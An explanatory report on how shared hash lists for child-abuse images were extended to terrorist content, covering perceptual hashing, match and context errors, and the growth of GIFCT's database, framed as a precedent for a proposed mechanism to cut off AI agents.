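# Function creep in shared safety lists: from child-abuse images to terrorist content, and what it suggests about cutting off AI agents

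## What is a shared hash list, and what counts as function creep?

A shared hash list is a collection of digital fingerprints that technology companies pool, so that when one service removes a picture, the others can recognise copies of it. The first lists covered images of child sexual abuse. Companies later used the same method on terrorist content, under criteria that have since widened. Supporters of a newer idea, a mechanism for cutting off AI agents (AI systems that act through tools, accounts and networks), justify it by the risk of catastrophic harm. The history of hash lists raises the question of whether this mechanism would also widen beyond its original purpose.

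### Exact and perceptual hashes

A hash is a string of numbers that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, so a service can keep the string, delete the file and still recognise the file when somebody uploads it again. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Microsoft on PhotoDNA, the best-known image hash. His paper *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) lists five requirements for a hash that has to cope with billions of uploads a day. Different pictures should give different hashes, and small edits to a picture should barely change its hash. The computation should give the same answer every time and use little computing power. Nobody should be able to rebuild the picture from the hash.

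Sharing depends on that last property. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to distribute or possess, so organisations cannot share a library of it, but they can share hashes. The protection is imperfect. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), the KU Leuven cryptographers Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel cite work in which neural networks partly reconstructed images from their PhotoDNA hashes. Martin Steinebach mentions similar experiments in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) and asks how much of a reconstructed image comes from the hash and how much from the images used to train the reconstruction system.

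No single hash meets all five demands. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 meets the first very well but fails the second. Farid computes the MD5 hash of the line "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing", then of the same line with a lower-case "a" at the start, and the two results look unrelated. Altering one pixel of a photograph or stripping its metadata is likewise enough to lose the match. Farid still thinks every service should run such hashes, because they almost never flag the wrong file.

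A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image, so near-copies still match. Deciding what counts as a near-copy requires a measure of distance and a cut-off. For example, PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, consists of 256 ones and zeros, and the distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 positions, as two runs of 256 coin tosses would. PDQ's developers treat a difference of 30 or less as a confident match (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*). A service that set the cut-off at 60 instead would catch more altered copies but also wrongly match more innocent pictures.

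### How PhotoDNA turns a picture into numbers

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's exact algorithm. The steps below come from Farid's overview, which builds a simple hash of the same family one stage at a time, and from Steinebach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, who gives the dimensions that outsiders have inferred for PhotoDNA.

1. The program converts the image to greyscale, taking a weighted sum of red, green and blue at each pixel. A change of tint now matters little.
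2. It shrinks the image to a small square of fixed size, 300 by 300 pixels in Farid's example and 26 by 26 in Steinebach's account. Copies at different resolutions come out nearly alike.
3. It filters the result by subtracting neighbouring pixels from one another, across and down. Flat areas go to zero and edges stand out, so the shapes in the scene survive and the overall brightness drops away.
4. It divides the square into a grid of 36 blocks. In PhotoDNA each block is 6 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by 2.
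5. It summarises the edges in each block. Farid's simple version takes one average per block. PhotoDNA takes four sums (rising and falling brightness, horizontally and vertically), each on a scale from 0 to 255, which makes 144 numbers for the whole picture.
6. It compares those 144 numbers with every entry on a list, using ordinary straight-line distance.

If *a* is the hash of the upload and *b* a hash on the list, the distance is

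$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

and the program declares a match when *d* falls below a threshold.

Farid uses a photograph of a welder to show how a threshold has to work. As he distorts the photograph more heavily, its distance from the original rises to 0.52 on his scale, while two unrelated pictures lie at 0.60 and 0.63. A usable threshold has to fall between 0.52 and 0.60, and with other pictures the gap may be narrower or missing. Steinebach found that the PhotoDNA hash copes well with recompression and badly with cropping. On PhotoDNA's own scale, which runs much higher, he needed a threshold between 125 and 150 to recognise copies with one row and one column of pixels trimmed, and between 225 and 250 for copies with nine of each trimmed. He knows of no official threshold and leaves the choice to whoever runs the software.

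### One image, from the analyst to another service

When someone finds a child-abuse image on a file-hosting site and reports it, the report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the United Kingdom. Both are clearinghouses that check reports and keep lists of hashes of the material they have confirmed. According to the slides for *Rethinking the detection of child sexual abuse imagery on the internet* (Bursztein et al., 2019), members of the public and online services both report to NCMEC, which refers cases to law enforcement and gets feedback from it. NCMEC received 3,000 reports in 1998 and 18.4 million in 2018.

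An analyst first opens the image and decides what it shows. The rule for the earliest PhotoDNA list was strict. Farid told Neil Fairbrother (2021) on the *Safeguarding Podcast* that every child on it was under 12, every image contained an explicit sexual act, and human moderators had vetted each one three times. Because the list was restricted to young children, analysts did not have to decide whether a teenager was 17 or 18, the hardest judgement in the field. Analysts also use the matching software themselves. The IWF's deputy chief executive recalled in Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) that his staff used to sit through whole videos until they found something, but with the video version of the tool they often needed only a minute or two.

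The clearinghouse makes the second decision when it adds the hash to its list and supplies the list to companies, which receive only the numbers. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) explain in *SoK*, a survey of content moderation on encrypted services, that the holders also keep the lists secret because a public list would help offenders evade detection and expose investigative methods. As a result, a user cannot readily verify that a service is looking only for what it claims.

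Some weeks later a man uploads a smaller, recompressed copy to a different service. That company has already decided to check uploads against the list and has chosen a threshold. Its software computes a hash, finds the entry and flags the file. According to Farid's overview, the company can then block the upload, send it to a reviewer, report it or apply any other policy it likes. Companies usually report CSAM to NCMEC, which may pass the report to the police, who may then ask a court for a warrant. Farid considers it one of the method's great strengths that one known picture can lead investigators to many more, because people who trade in such images tend to hold thousands. Any new images they find can go on the list.

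If the analyst wrongly adds a picture to the list, the software will flag it on every service that uses the list, and only a person who opens the flagged file can notice the mistake.

None of the algorithm's six steps refers to children or crime. Farid's diagram of the process uses a sunflower, a welder and a dog as its "offending" images, and the code would block copies of these as efficiently as copies of any other image. In the podcast, he distinguishes the algorithm, which turns any image into a signature, from the database, and calls the technology useless without the database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body behind the shared terrorism list, uses the same tools. Tom Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, names MD5, PDQ and PhotoDNA among them.

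A machine-learning classifier is harder to repurpose than a hash list. A classifier trained to spot nudity needs new examples and more training before it can spot a flag, whereas a hash list needs only one more entry. The purposes a hash-matching system may serve therefore depend on what people choose to put on the list, and inspecting the matching code would not reveal them.

### Match errors and context errors

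The software can make a match error, which means it flags the wrong picture. The number of match errors depends on the error rate and the number of uploads. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Farid (2019) put Facebook's traffic at about one billion uploads a day and PhotoDNA's expected error rate at about 1 in 50 billion. In a later overview, he calls a rate of 1 in 10,000 untenable for a large platform. The illustrative figures below show how much the rate matters, treating each rate as the chance that one innocent upload matches anything on the list.

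| Assumed error rate per upload | False matches per day at one billion uploads |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.02 (one every 50 days) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |

One employee could review every false match in very little time at the first rate, but the second rate would require a large department.

There is disagreement about which of these is closer to the truth. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no published method behind the figure of 1 in 50 billion. They also quote requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, which list the same number as a target. To test the figure, they ran leaked PhotoDNA code on unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces. At a threshold of 150, they found one false match among about 198,000 distinct photographs. They estimated that false matches were about thirty times as common at 175. But the stricter threshold of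 150 missed 24.1% of the pairs that it should have recognised as the same picture.

The test found one false match among 198,000 photographs, which make almost 20 billion pairs, so its error rate was roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons. Farid's figure of 1 in 50 billion is not far from that if it is also a rate per comparison. In that case, a longer list produces more false matches even if the matching software stays the same, because a service compares each upload with the whole list. With 80,000 entries, the size Farid gave in the podcast, and an error rate of 1 in 50 billion per comparison, a billion uploads a day would produce about 1,600 false matches a day. Ten times as many entries would produce 16,000.

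The test produced only one false match, which is weak evidence for a rate, and it used frontal portraits of celebrities, which resemble one another more than a random day's uploads do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could not get access to real CSAM data and acknowledge that error rates on it may be somewhat lower. They cite Meta's reported false positive rate of 0.12% for 2024, after appeals. That is presumably a share of flagged items rather than of all uploads, since 0.12% of a billion daily uploads would be 1.2 million mistakes a day.

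A context error is a different failure, in which the software flags the right picture but removing it is still wrong. For example, an armed group might post a video of itself killing a prisoner to win recruits, a newspaper might post a clip of it in a report on the killing, and a human rights organisation might store it as evidence. All three files can have the same hash because the hash describes only the image, so neither a better algorithm nor a stricter threshold will help. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar distinction when it examined Facebook's claims about automated removal of terrorist content. It separated the question of how much material the software misidentified from how often genuine material appeared in posts with another purpose.

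Context errors are rare with the original lists of child-abuse images. Almost nothing an ordinary user could write beside a picture of a child being raped would make it acceptable to post. Terrorist content is different, because reporters, researchers and opponents of a group all have reasons to show its material. According to Thorley, a match on GIFCT's list prompts a review, each member company judges the file under its own policies, and members can record that they disagree with an entry. This safeguard can catch context errors if the reviewer looks at the whole post and has time to think about it.

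### What function creep means

People who study surveillance have used the phrase "function creep" for years, usually without defining it, for the gradual spread of a system beyond its original purpose. Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, tried to make the complaint precise in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defining function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's ...".

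In this definition, "proper activity" means that the system must have a settled purpose. "Transformative" rules out mere growth, so adding the ten-thousandth verified image to a list of child-abuse images is not creep. "Imperceptibly" separates creep from innovation. In an abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops explains that the worry comes partly from the change itself and partly from a failure to acknowledge it as a change that needs discussion. The change looks linear but isn't. Hash lists fit this description uncomfortably well, because each addition is one more string of numbers of the same length as the last, and a graph of the total would not show a change in the kind of material listed.

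An addition can be contestable without being wrong. Farid has argued for years that companies should remove far more than CSAM, and his testimony dismisses the slippery-slope objection because societies already restrict some speech offline without the predicted disaster. His concern is whether the additions do harm. One could accept his view of every category he wants to add and still agree with Koops that someone should have recognized each addition as a decision and argued for it in the open.

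An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, objects to the definition. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so talk of creep wrongly presents their normal operation as an exception. This seems right for the matching code, which was general from the start. It is less persuasive for the lists, which began with a narrow, stated rule of admission that people could check. One can compare that rule with the one in force later. If the rule has changed in kind without a public decision, Koops's term applies.

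### Four ways a list can widen

Koops's definition does not specify which part of a system has to change. A hash list has four parts that could change, each independently of the others. The same four apply to a power to cut off AI agents, with dangerous events in place of pictures.

The most obvious change is in the kind of content a list covers. A list of abuse images might grow to include images of older teenagers, or drawings, and its operators might start a second list for a different subject. GIFCT has expanded its written criteria, which it calls its taxonomy, to include attackers' manifestos. New kinds of content tend to be harder to judge, so they tend to cause more context errors.

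A list can also gain participants. Microsoft began using PhotoDNA on its own services in 2009, followed by Facebook in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. By 2023 the European Commission had counted more than 150 organisations using it, according to a report quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. The entries on the list may stay the same, but one analyst's decision now affects far more people, and a user whose picture is removed from one service is less likely to be able to post it on another.

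The consequences of a match can also widen, from removing a file to closing the account or calling the police. YouTube's Content ID, a matching system for copyrighted material, lets the owner respond to the same match by blocking the video, tracking its views or earning money from it. Companies set these policies themselves and the list does not record them, so a system can become much harsher without any new hashes. This kind of widening is probably the hardest to see from outside. It also makes every error of either type more serious. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that users whom a service wrongly flags may lose access to their accounts and personal data during an appeal.

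The last kind of function creep is the move from voluntary to compulsory use. Companies adopted PhotoDNA at their own pace, as the gap between 2009 and 2016 shows, and they still choose their own thresholds and responses. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe European Union proposals for mandatory detection of CSAM, which would have software check images on the user's own device before encryption. When Apple and a separate academic group proposed similar designs in 2021, Scheffler and Mayer recount, civil society groups feared that the systems would soon extend to other content, especially under pressure from foreign governments. A company can ignore an entry it doubts on a voluntary list, but if the law requires it to act on every match, whoever decides what goes on the list also decides what people may send.

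## How did a tool for child-abuse images come to be used on terrorist content?

Technology companies were slow to accept hash matching even for child-abuse images. Farid testified that by the mid-1990s American law enforcement had suppressed CSAM so well that NCMEC thought the problem nearly solved, but the internet then brought the trade back. In 2003 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, asked executives of the largest technology firms to propose a remedy. By Farid's account, they did nothing for five years. Microsoft then invited him to one of the industry's yearly meetings, and within a year PhotoDNA was in use.

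Farid thinks the companies delayed because they feared that if software could remove CSAM efficiently, they would have no defence for leaving other abuses alone. He is guessing at their motives, and he has criticised them for years. Still, what he thinks they feared happened fairly quickly. By the end of 2016, Facebook, Twitter and Google had followed Microsoft in adopting PhotoDNA, and the four companies had agreed to build a second shared list, for terrorist images and videos.

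### Attacks and pressure from governments

The Islamic State group (IS) was using social media to recruit followers when its attackers killed at least 129 people in Paris in November 2015. A few weeks later a married couple shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California, and Facebook found a post in which the wife had pledged allegiance to the group's leader. Within days, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr introduced a bill that would have made social media companies report terrorist activity to law enforcement (Abdollah, 2016, *Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online*). Critics pointed out that the bill did not define "terrorist activity". In January 2016 the White House sent the attorney general and the heads of the FBI and the National Security Agency to Silicon Valley to discuss, among other things, how technology could identify terrorist content.

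European governments were pressing the same companies. Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a unit in July 2015 to find terrorist material and refer it to the companies for removal. In December the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, a series of meetings between governments and internet companies. In March 2016, IS militants killed more than 30 people at Brussels airport and on the city's metro.

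By that summer, YouTube and Facebook had begun on their own to use hashes to block or quickly remove copies of IS videos, according to Fortune's *Google, Facebook Quietly Move Toward Automatic Blocking of Extremist Videos* (2016), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the practice. The technology came from copyright enforcement, where services had long used it to catch pirated videos, so PhotoDNA was only one source of the matching software. Campaigners and officials also took from child protection the idea of a list that companies share and an argument for having one.

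### eGLYPH and the argument from analogy

The Counter Extremism Project (CEP), an American non-profit whose founders included a former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, made that argument most forcefully. Farid was its senior adviser. On 17 June 2016, days after a gunman who had pledged allegiance to IS killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, CEP announced a new tool (Politico, *New Tool Aims to Block ISIL on Social Networks*, 2016). CEP called it eGLYPH.

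eGLYPH applies the principle of PhotoDNA to video and audio as well as still images. A video contains far more data than a photograph, but most of one frame repeats the frame before it. When a person talks to a camera, the background barely changes. Farid told Scientific American's *When Hatred Goes Viral* that eGLYPH saves computing power by analysing the changes between frames. The resulting hash can identify a whole video or a particular scene within it.

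CEP also wanted to run the list. Its chief executive, Mark Wallace, told reporters that CEP would oversee the list, that companies, government agencies and non-governmental organisations would help to fill it, and that governments would probably play a key part in deciding what counted as extremist (Kavanaugh, *The controversial algorithm that could scrub the internet of ISIS propaganda*). According to PRI (2017), CEP also proposed a National Office for Reporting Extremism, which would keep a sweeping database for technology companies to use.

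Supporters argued that PhotoDNA had worked, and Farid later told Congress that it accounted for more than 95% of the reports NCMEC received in 2018. It was also free, and the Counter Extremism Project (CEP) offered eGLYPH to social media companies at no charge. CEP's *Tech Companies Fail to Curb Online Abuses* explains that Farid made his technology freely available to answer the companies' claim that nothing could be done. The harm was also grave, since officials believed that IS videos were inspiring murders.

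Farid's testimony responds to the complaint that terrorism is hard to define. He concedes that some material is difficult to classify, but says large amounts are clearly illegal or against a service's own rules, and he sees no reason for indecision there. He adds that companies already ban legal pornography because they would lose advertisers, so they can hardly cite free expression when asked to remove a beheading video. Wallace made a similar argument in DW's *New tool to fight IS propaganda online* (2016), saying that companies should start with the worst execution and torture videos because everyone could agree on those.

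But once the worst videos were gone, Wallace said, "let's discuss progressively other forms of content". The interviewer asked whether repressive governments might use such a database against legitimate political speech. Wallace answered that CEP would license the software only for use against child pornography and extremism. That restriction would have done little, because a government that calls its opponents extremists would be asking for a use the licence allowed, and YouTube and Facebook already had matching software that did not depend on CEP's permission.

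### "They would all come knocking"

None of the big companies took up CEP's offer. Facebook's head of policy, Monika Bickert, had led a call in late April with YouTube, Twitter, the network company Cloudflare and others to discuss a common approach. Fortune reports that the participants considered CEP's system, a new non-profit body under the industry's control, and an expansion of an existing one. Every option used hashes. Three people who knew about the call said the companies were wary of letting an outside group decide what was unacceptable.

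In anonymous remarks to newspapers, the companies gave other reasons for objecting to a shared list. They said there was no consensus, in the United States or globally, on what a terrorist image was, and that such a list might lead them to delete material posted by researchers or news organisations. They also expected governments to make demands on any database, and some governments to use it against legitimate political content. One technology officer told the Washington Post that as soon as governments heard of a central database, "they would all come knocking". The Benton Institute's *There's a new tool to take down terrorism images online* summarises the Post's report of these objections.

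These were serious objections, and independent specialists shared the first. Seamus Hughes, deputy director of George Washington University's Program on Extremism, told Reuters that copyright infringement and child pornography are clearly illegal, whereas extremist content lies on a spectrum and companies draw the line in different places. Still, the companies had mixed motives. They generally disliked outside interference, and two of them were already blocking IS videos but declined to discuss it. Reuters' sources on the practice said the companies kept quiet partly because they feared repressive governments would insist on the same technology to censor opponents.

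### What changed by December

On 5 December 2016, less than six months after CEP's announcement, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube said they would create a shared database of hashes. Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online* sets out the terms. A company that had removed a terrorist image or video could add the file's hash, and the others could check their services for copies. Each company would judge matches under its own policies rather than remove them automatically, and would handle its own appeals and review government requests as it had before.

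The companies still had not agreed on a definition of terrorism. They had set things up so that they didn't need one and no outside group would supply one. Instead, they promised to share only "the most extreme and egregious" material, the kind most likely to break all four companies' rules. A Facebook spokeswoman told Abdollah that this meant recruitment and beheading videos.

The promise described content that all four companies would reject, but each company decided what to contribute, so one company's approval was enough to add a hash. Companies that used the child-abuse lists relied on clearinghouse analysts who worked full time on one kind of material, and the earliest PhotoDNA list had a strict rule about the age of the child and the act shown. The new database started with neither the analysts nor such a rule, so by insisting on control, the companies had left out much of what had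 kept the original lists narrow.

The most direct explanation for the companies' speed comes from Abdollah's report for the Associated Press, which said the project aimed to ease governments' concerns and "derail proposed new federal legislation". Pressure from Europe is also well documented. At a meeting on 19 October, some member states called for industry to identify terrorist material automatically, without waiting for referrals. A month before the companies' announcement, the Council of the European Union's *EU Internet Forum* (2016), a note preparing the forum's next ministerial meeting, listed the launch of a "Joint Referrals Platform with industry" among the planned results. It also asked governments whether they saw "a pressing need for legislation". The companies announced their database on the Monday, and ministers welcomed it at the forum that Thursday.

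Evelyn Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), a study of cooperation between platforms, makes the stronger claim that EU legislators' threats to legislate if companies did not adopt "voluntary" measures led directly to the founding of GIFCT. The evidence that government pressure led to the database itself is a little weaker. The November note poses legislation as a question and mentions that companies were complying with most requests. The companies had also been discussing a shared system since April, and Facebook had surveyed others about it by June. Government pressure probably determined when and how publicly the database appeared, but it may not have been the only reason the companies created it.

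Governments and companies also described the result differently. In *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the press conference* (2016), Dimitris Avramopoulos, the EU's commissioner for home affairs, said that "we have established" the tool together with the companies, to make sure that marked content "never reappears online". He presented it as the natural next step after Europol's referrals, about 90% of which had led to removals. A year later, in *Fighting terrorism online* (2017), he said that the database would make removals "permanent and irreversible". The companies had promised only to look at matches and decide whether to remove the content. Twitter's part was more limited still. In the European Commission's *EU Internet Forum*, its representative said that it would share image hashes manually and from time to time.

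Avramopoulos's version suggests how a government could influence the list without having access to it. Europol refers a video, a company removes it under its own rules, and the company may then share the hash with the other companies. *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing* (Heller, 2019) reports, from interviews with people affiliated with GIFCT, that governments could not see the entries and that a referral would not necessarily lead to one. These limits do protect against the demands the anonymous officer expected, but each company is still free to hash whatever a referral has led it to delete.

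The move to terrorist content fits Koops's definition of function creep only in part. It brought in a new kind of material for which the old justification did not obviously hold, and no legislature voted on it. But the companies started a separate list and left the NCMEC and IWF lists unchanged. The definition also requires the change to be imperceptible, whereas the companies announced this one and newspapers printed the objections the same week.

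### From a database to a forum

The database began operating in the spring of 2017. In March, according to Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, Avramopoulos met representatives of Google, Facebook and Twitter to speed up the work. Then jihadist attacks in London and Manchester put the subject at the top of the agenda for a summit of EU leaders on 22 June. Donald Tusk, who chaired it, called for new tools to detect and remove terrorist material automatically, and added, "if need be we are ready to adopt relevant legislation". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he was satisfied that the leaders had opened the possibility of a European law, as AFP reported in *EU leaders urge Internet giants to fight online extremism* (2017).

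The summit's conclusions had become firmer during drafting. *Bozza di conclusioni del Consiglio europeo del 22 e 23 giugno 2017* (European Council, 2017), the draft, said that efforts to develop a forum with industry "should be supported". In the final text, the European Council (2017) "expects industry to establish an Industry Forum", with legislation to follow "if necessary". Three days later, on 26 June, the four companies announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The milder draft shows that work on the forum had begun before the summit, so the leaders were demanding something they knew was on its way. The threat of a law made it harder for the companies to let the forum lapse afterwards.

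In Google's *Update on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, the companies describe GIFCT as building on the groundwork of the EU Internet Forum, particularly through the database, which by then held more than 40,000 hashes. GIFCT added research and knowledge-sharing with smaller firms. The original four companies still dominated, and one of them ran the database.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

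Supporters were right that the matching software would work on terrorist videos, but their analogy with child-abuse images is weak for errors of context. Andy Sellars, a technology lawyer at Boston University, told Vice in the week of the December announcement that child pornography is the only case in which media is contraband by definition. Hugh Handeyside of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the two kinds of material in the same Vice report: "The first is always illegal, the second may be news."

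Even child-abuse lists have produced a few disputes. In 2008 the IWF listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions, and British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry. Douek adds that the listing stopped most British users from editing any Wikipedia page. Disputes over terrorist content are routine, starting with which groups count as terrorist. Vice gave the example of Hamas, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation and which has also won parliamentary elections. Company rules differed too. Facebook prohibited praise for terrorist groups, while YouTube prohibited recruitment and incitement, so the same video could break one company's rules and comply with the other's. The hash that one company shares with another doesn't include the reasons for the first removal.

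The Syrian Archive, a non-profit group, collects videos as evidence of war crimes in Syria. Heller reports that Google had taken down 123,229, or about one in ten, of the 1,177,394 videos the group backed up between 2012 and 2018. The figure shows how often a large service removed material that somebody was keeping as evidence, in the name of fighting extremism. It does not measure errors in the shared database, because the group's founder blamed YouTube's machine-learning system, which is separate.

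Supporters also assumed that removing terrorist material would reduce the harm. Distributing an abuse image harms the child in it even if no viewer ever commits another crime, but propaganda does harm mostly through what viewers go on to do. Researchers disagree about how often viewers act on it. John Horgan, a psychologist who studies terrorists, argued in January 2016 that many people acquire radical views only after joining a group, and that much online support for IS begins and ends online. His argument weakens the case for removing every sympathetic post more than the case for removing a recruitment video that tells people where to go.

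The argument from analogy is strongest for small services, because a company with a handful of employees cannot maintain a team of Arabic-speaking analysts. When Twitter began suspending IS supporters, they posted links to files on sites such as justpaste.it, sendvid.com and archive.org, which Heller considers a deliberate attempt to exploit smaller companies' limited resources. Facebook made the same case for cooperation in *Hard Questions* (2017), arguing that work on its own service was not enough because "terrorists can jump from platform to platform". A shared list gives a small service the benefit of reviews it could not do itself, but that service is also the least able to check whether the reviewers were right.

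Livestreamed attacks strengthen the case. When a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, fewer than 200 people watched it live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and deleted about 300,000 that had got through. Reviewers could not have opened 1.5 million files in a day, and hardly any of the uploaders can have been reporters or investigators. A murderer's film of his victims also resembles an abuse image, and differs from a recruitment speech, in that making it was part of the crime. Later that year another gunman broadcast an attack in Halle, Germany, and Douek notes that GIFCT's enlarged capacity got some of the credit for keeping the video from spreading widely.

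Hash matching cannot stop the first broadcast, because there is nothing to match until someone has seen the video and added its hash to the list. It also stops copies only on services that check the list. When a racist gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming site Twitch cut off his broadcast within two minutes, and GIFCT's members identified about 870 distinct images and videos of the attack, but reporters kept finding copies. According to New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, the video host Streamable appears to have played a significant role in keeping the footage available.

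## How far has the terrorism list widened since 2017?

The founders of GIFCT set a firmer limit on the shared database than they had announced. According to GIFCT's (2021) review of the database's rules, a hash originally qualified only if a member had removed the file as terrorist content and it came from a group on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. In practice, nearly every entry concerned the Islamic State, al-Qaeda, the Taliban or another group the UN had designated. Outsiders could not see the entries, but they could look up the groups, so the rule was almost as definite as the age limit on the first PhotoDNA list.

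GIFCT's accounts of that starting point differ slightly. In 2021 it named the UN's consolidated list, which combines all the Security Council's sanctions lists. Its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* gives the limit as the 1267 list, which covers al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The UN moved the Taliban to a separate list in 2011, so a Taliban video would have qualified under the first description but not the second.

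### Attackers' own footage

The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 did not belong to any group on the UN list, so the rule would have kept his video out of the database. GIFCT (2020) says it made an exception for him because the video and his manifesto were spreading quickly between services and New Zealand's authorities had declared both illegal. The exception had little effect on the manifesto, because the database could not yet take PDF files.

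In April the companies turned the exception into a standing procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. GIFCT (2019) said its July announcements built on the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to act against such material. In September GIFCT said it would become an independent organisation and added "violent extremists" to its mission.

The protocol allowed members to add an attacker's footage if it met four conditions. The event had to be an act of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The attacker or an accomplice had to have recorded or livestreamed it. The footage had to show murder or attempted murder. It also had to be circulating on members' services, or so widely elsewhere that it looked certain to reach them.

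None of the conditions mentions the UN, and the words "mass violence" cover attacks with no political motive. In a chapter of the 2021 review, the academics Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole include the political nature of the act among the usual elements of a definition of terrorism. By the end of 2025 GIFCT had created labels for 13 attacks.

| Attack | Date | What happened, by GIFCT's description | Hashes, end of 2025 |
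|---|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India | June 2022 | Attackers released a video of a killing | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | March 2019 | Livestreamed attack on two mosques | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, US | May 2022 | Livestreamed attack on a supermarket | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany | October 2019 | Livestreamed attack on a synagogue | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, Russia | December 2025 | Livestreamed stabbing of one person | 6,652 |
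| Memphis, US | September 2022 | Livestreamed attack on a store, one of a series in the city | 3,703 |
| Eskişehir, Türkiye | August 2024 | Livestreamed stabbing of several people | 1,378 |
| Volgograd, Russia | August 2024 | Killing and hostage-taking linked to the Islamic State | 840 |
| Levittown, US | January 2024 | Livestreamed "violent extremist event" | 757 |
| Glendale, US | May 2020 | Livestreamed attack on an entertainment district | 572 |
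| Pirkkala, Finland | May 2025 | Livestreamed stabbing of several people | 99 |
| Perry, US | January 2024 | Livestreamed attack on a high school | 41 |
| Louisville, US | April 2023 | Livestreamed attack at a bank | 3 |

The attacks in Memphis, Louisville and Perry seem the least likely to have been terrorism. GIFCT mentions no cause behind any of them. The Louisville gunman worked at the bank he attacked, and the Perry gunman was a pupil at the school. Together they account for 3,747 hashes, less than 0.2% of the database.

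The companies have a good practical reason to ignore motive. Copies of a livestream spread within hours, but investigators may need months to work out why somebody killed, and sometimes they never do. If the companies had to establish a political aim first, they would often add the hash too late to be useful. But a body founded to fight terrorism now also handles murders that most definitions of terrorism exclude, which is a change in kind, though a small and easily defended one.

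In Udaipur, two men killed a Hindu tailor and published a video presenting the murder as revenge for an insult to the Prophet Muhammad. The ideological motive makes the killing a better fit for the remit than Louisville. But it has more hashes than Christchurch, where 51 people died, and the number reflects how many versions of the video members found and hashed. The video became part of a bitter argument between Hindus and Muslims in India. Some people presumably posted it to condemn the killers, but their copies have the same label as those posted by admirers.

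The Udaipur total has also fallen. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) gave the label's share as 9%, apparently of all 2.3 million hashes, which would be about 200,000. GIFCT explains that members sometimes withdraw hashes from the list, for example because they no longer have the original file to check, or because a group has changed how it uses an image. Its figures do not show why the Udaipur total fell.

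GIFCT revised its whole procedure for responding to attacks in September 2025. The new categories include one for attackers who were active online but filmed nothing, and one for events where the facts are still unclear. Members can add hashes only in a "Perpetrator Content Incident", which has to be approved by GIFCT's Operating Board, where the large companies sit. GIFCT activated its procedures 14 times in 2025, but only the activations for Pirkkala and Odintsovo produced hash labels. The range of violent events GIFCT responds to has therefore widened much faster than the list itself.

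### Manifestos, and a complaint that the list was too narrow

The next change began with a human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants reported that many of the people they consulted thought the database reflected a bias in counter-terrorism, concentrating on Islamist groups and neglecting white supremacists. The UN list made this almost inevitable, because it contains few groups that are not Islamist, and much far-right violence comes from people who belong to no organisation.

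Nicholas Rasmussen and Johannah Lowin, who then ran GIFCT, used three manifestos to argue for widening the database. Anders Breivik published a 1,518-page manifesto before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011. The Christchurch gunman cited Breivik's attack as an inspiration, and the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso in 2019 cited the Christchurch manifesto. None of the three manifestos qualified for the database, because the attackers were not on any UN list and the documents circulated as PDFs.

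GIFCT commissioned five papers from outside experts and interviewed its members. It then announced three additions:

- manifestos by violent extremist and terrorist attackers
- publications that carry a terrorist group's branding
- web addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps platforms deal with such material

The last of these also brought in government lists. Tech Against Terrorism's flagging system covers the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and far-right groups designated by the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). GIFCT's members had worried about relying on national lists, but hashing the addresses the system flags would mean accepting five governments' decisions about which far-right groups to designate.

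Several of the experts' proposals went much further. Byman and Meserole divided content into four tiers. The top two covered depictions of terrorist violence and calls for it. The third covered promotion of an extremist ideology without any call to violence, and the fourth covered hateful or dehumanising ideas. Their example of the fourth was a tweet in which Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, claimed that fear of Muslims is rational. They acknowledged that material in the lower tiers overlaps with mainstream politics, and proposed that files in those tiers qualify only if they had a clear link to a designated group or person.

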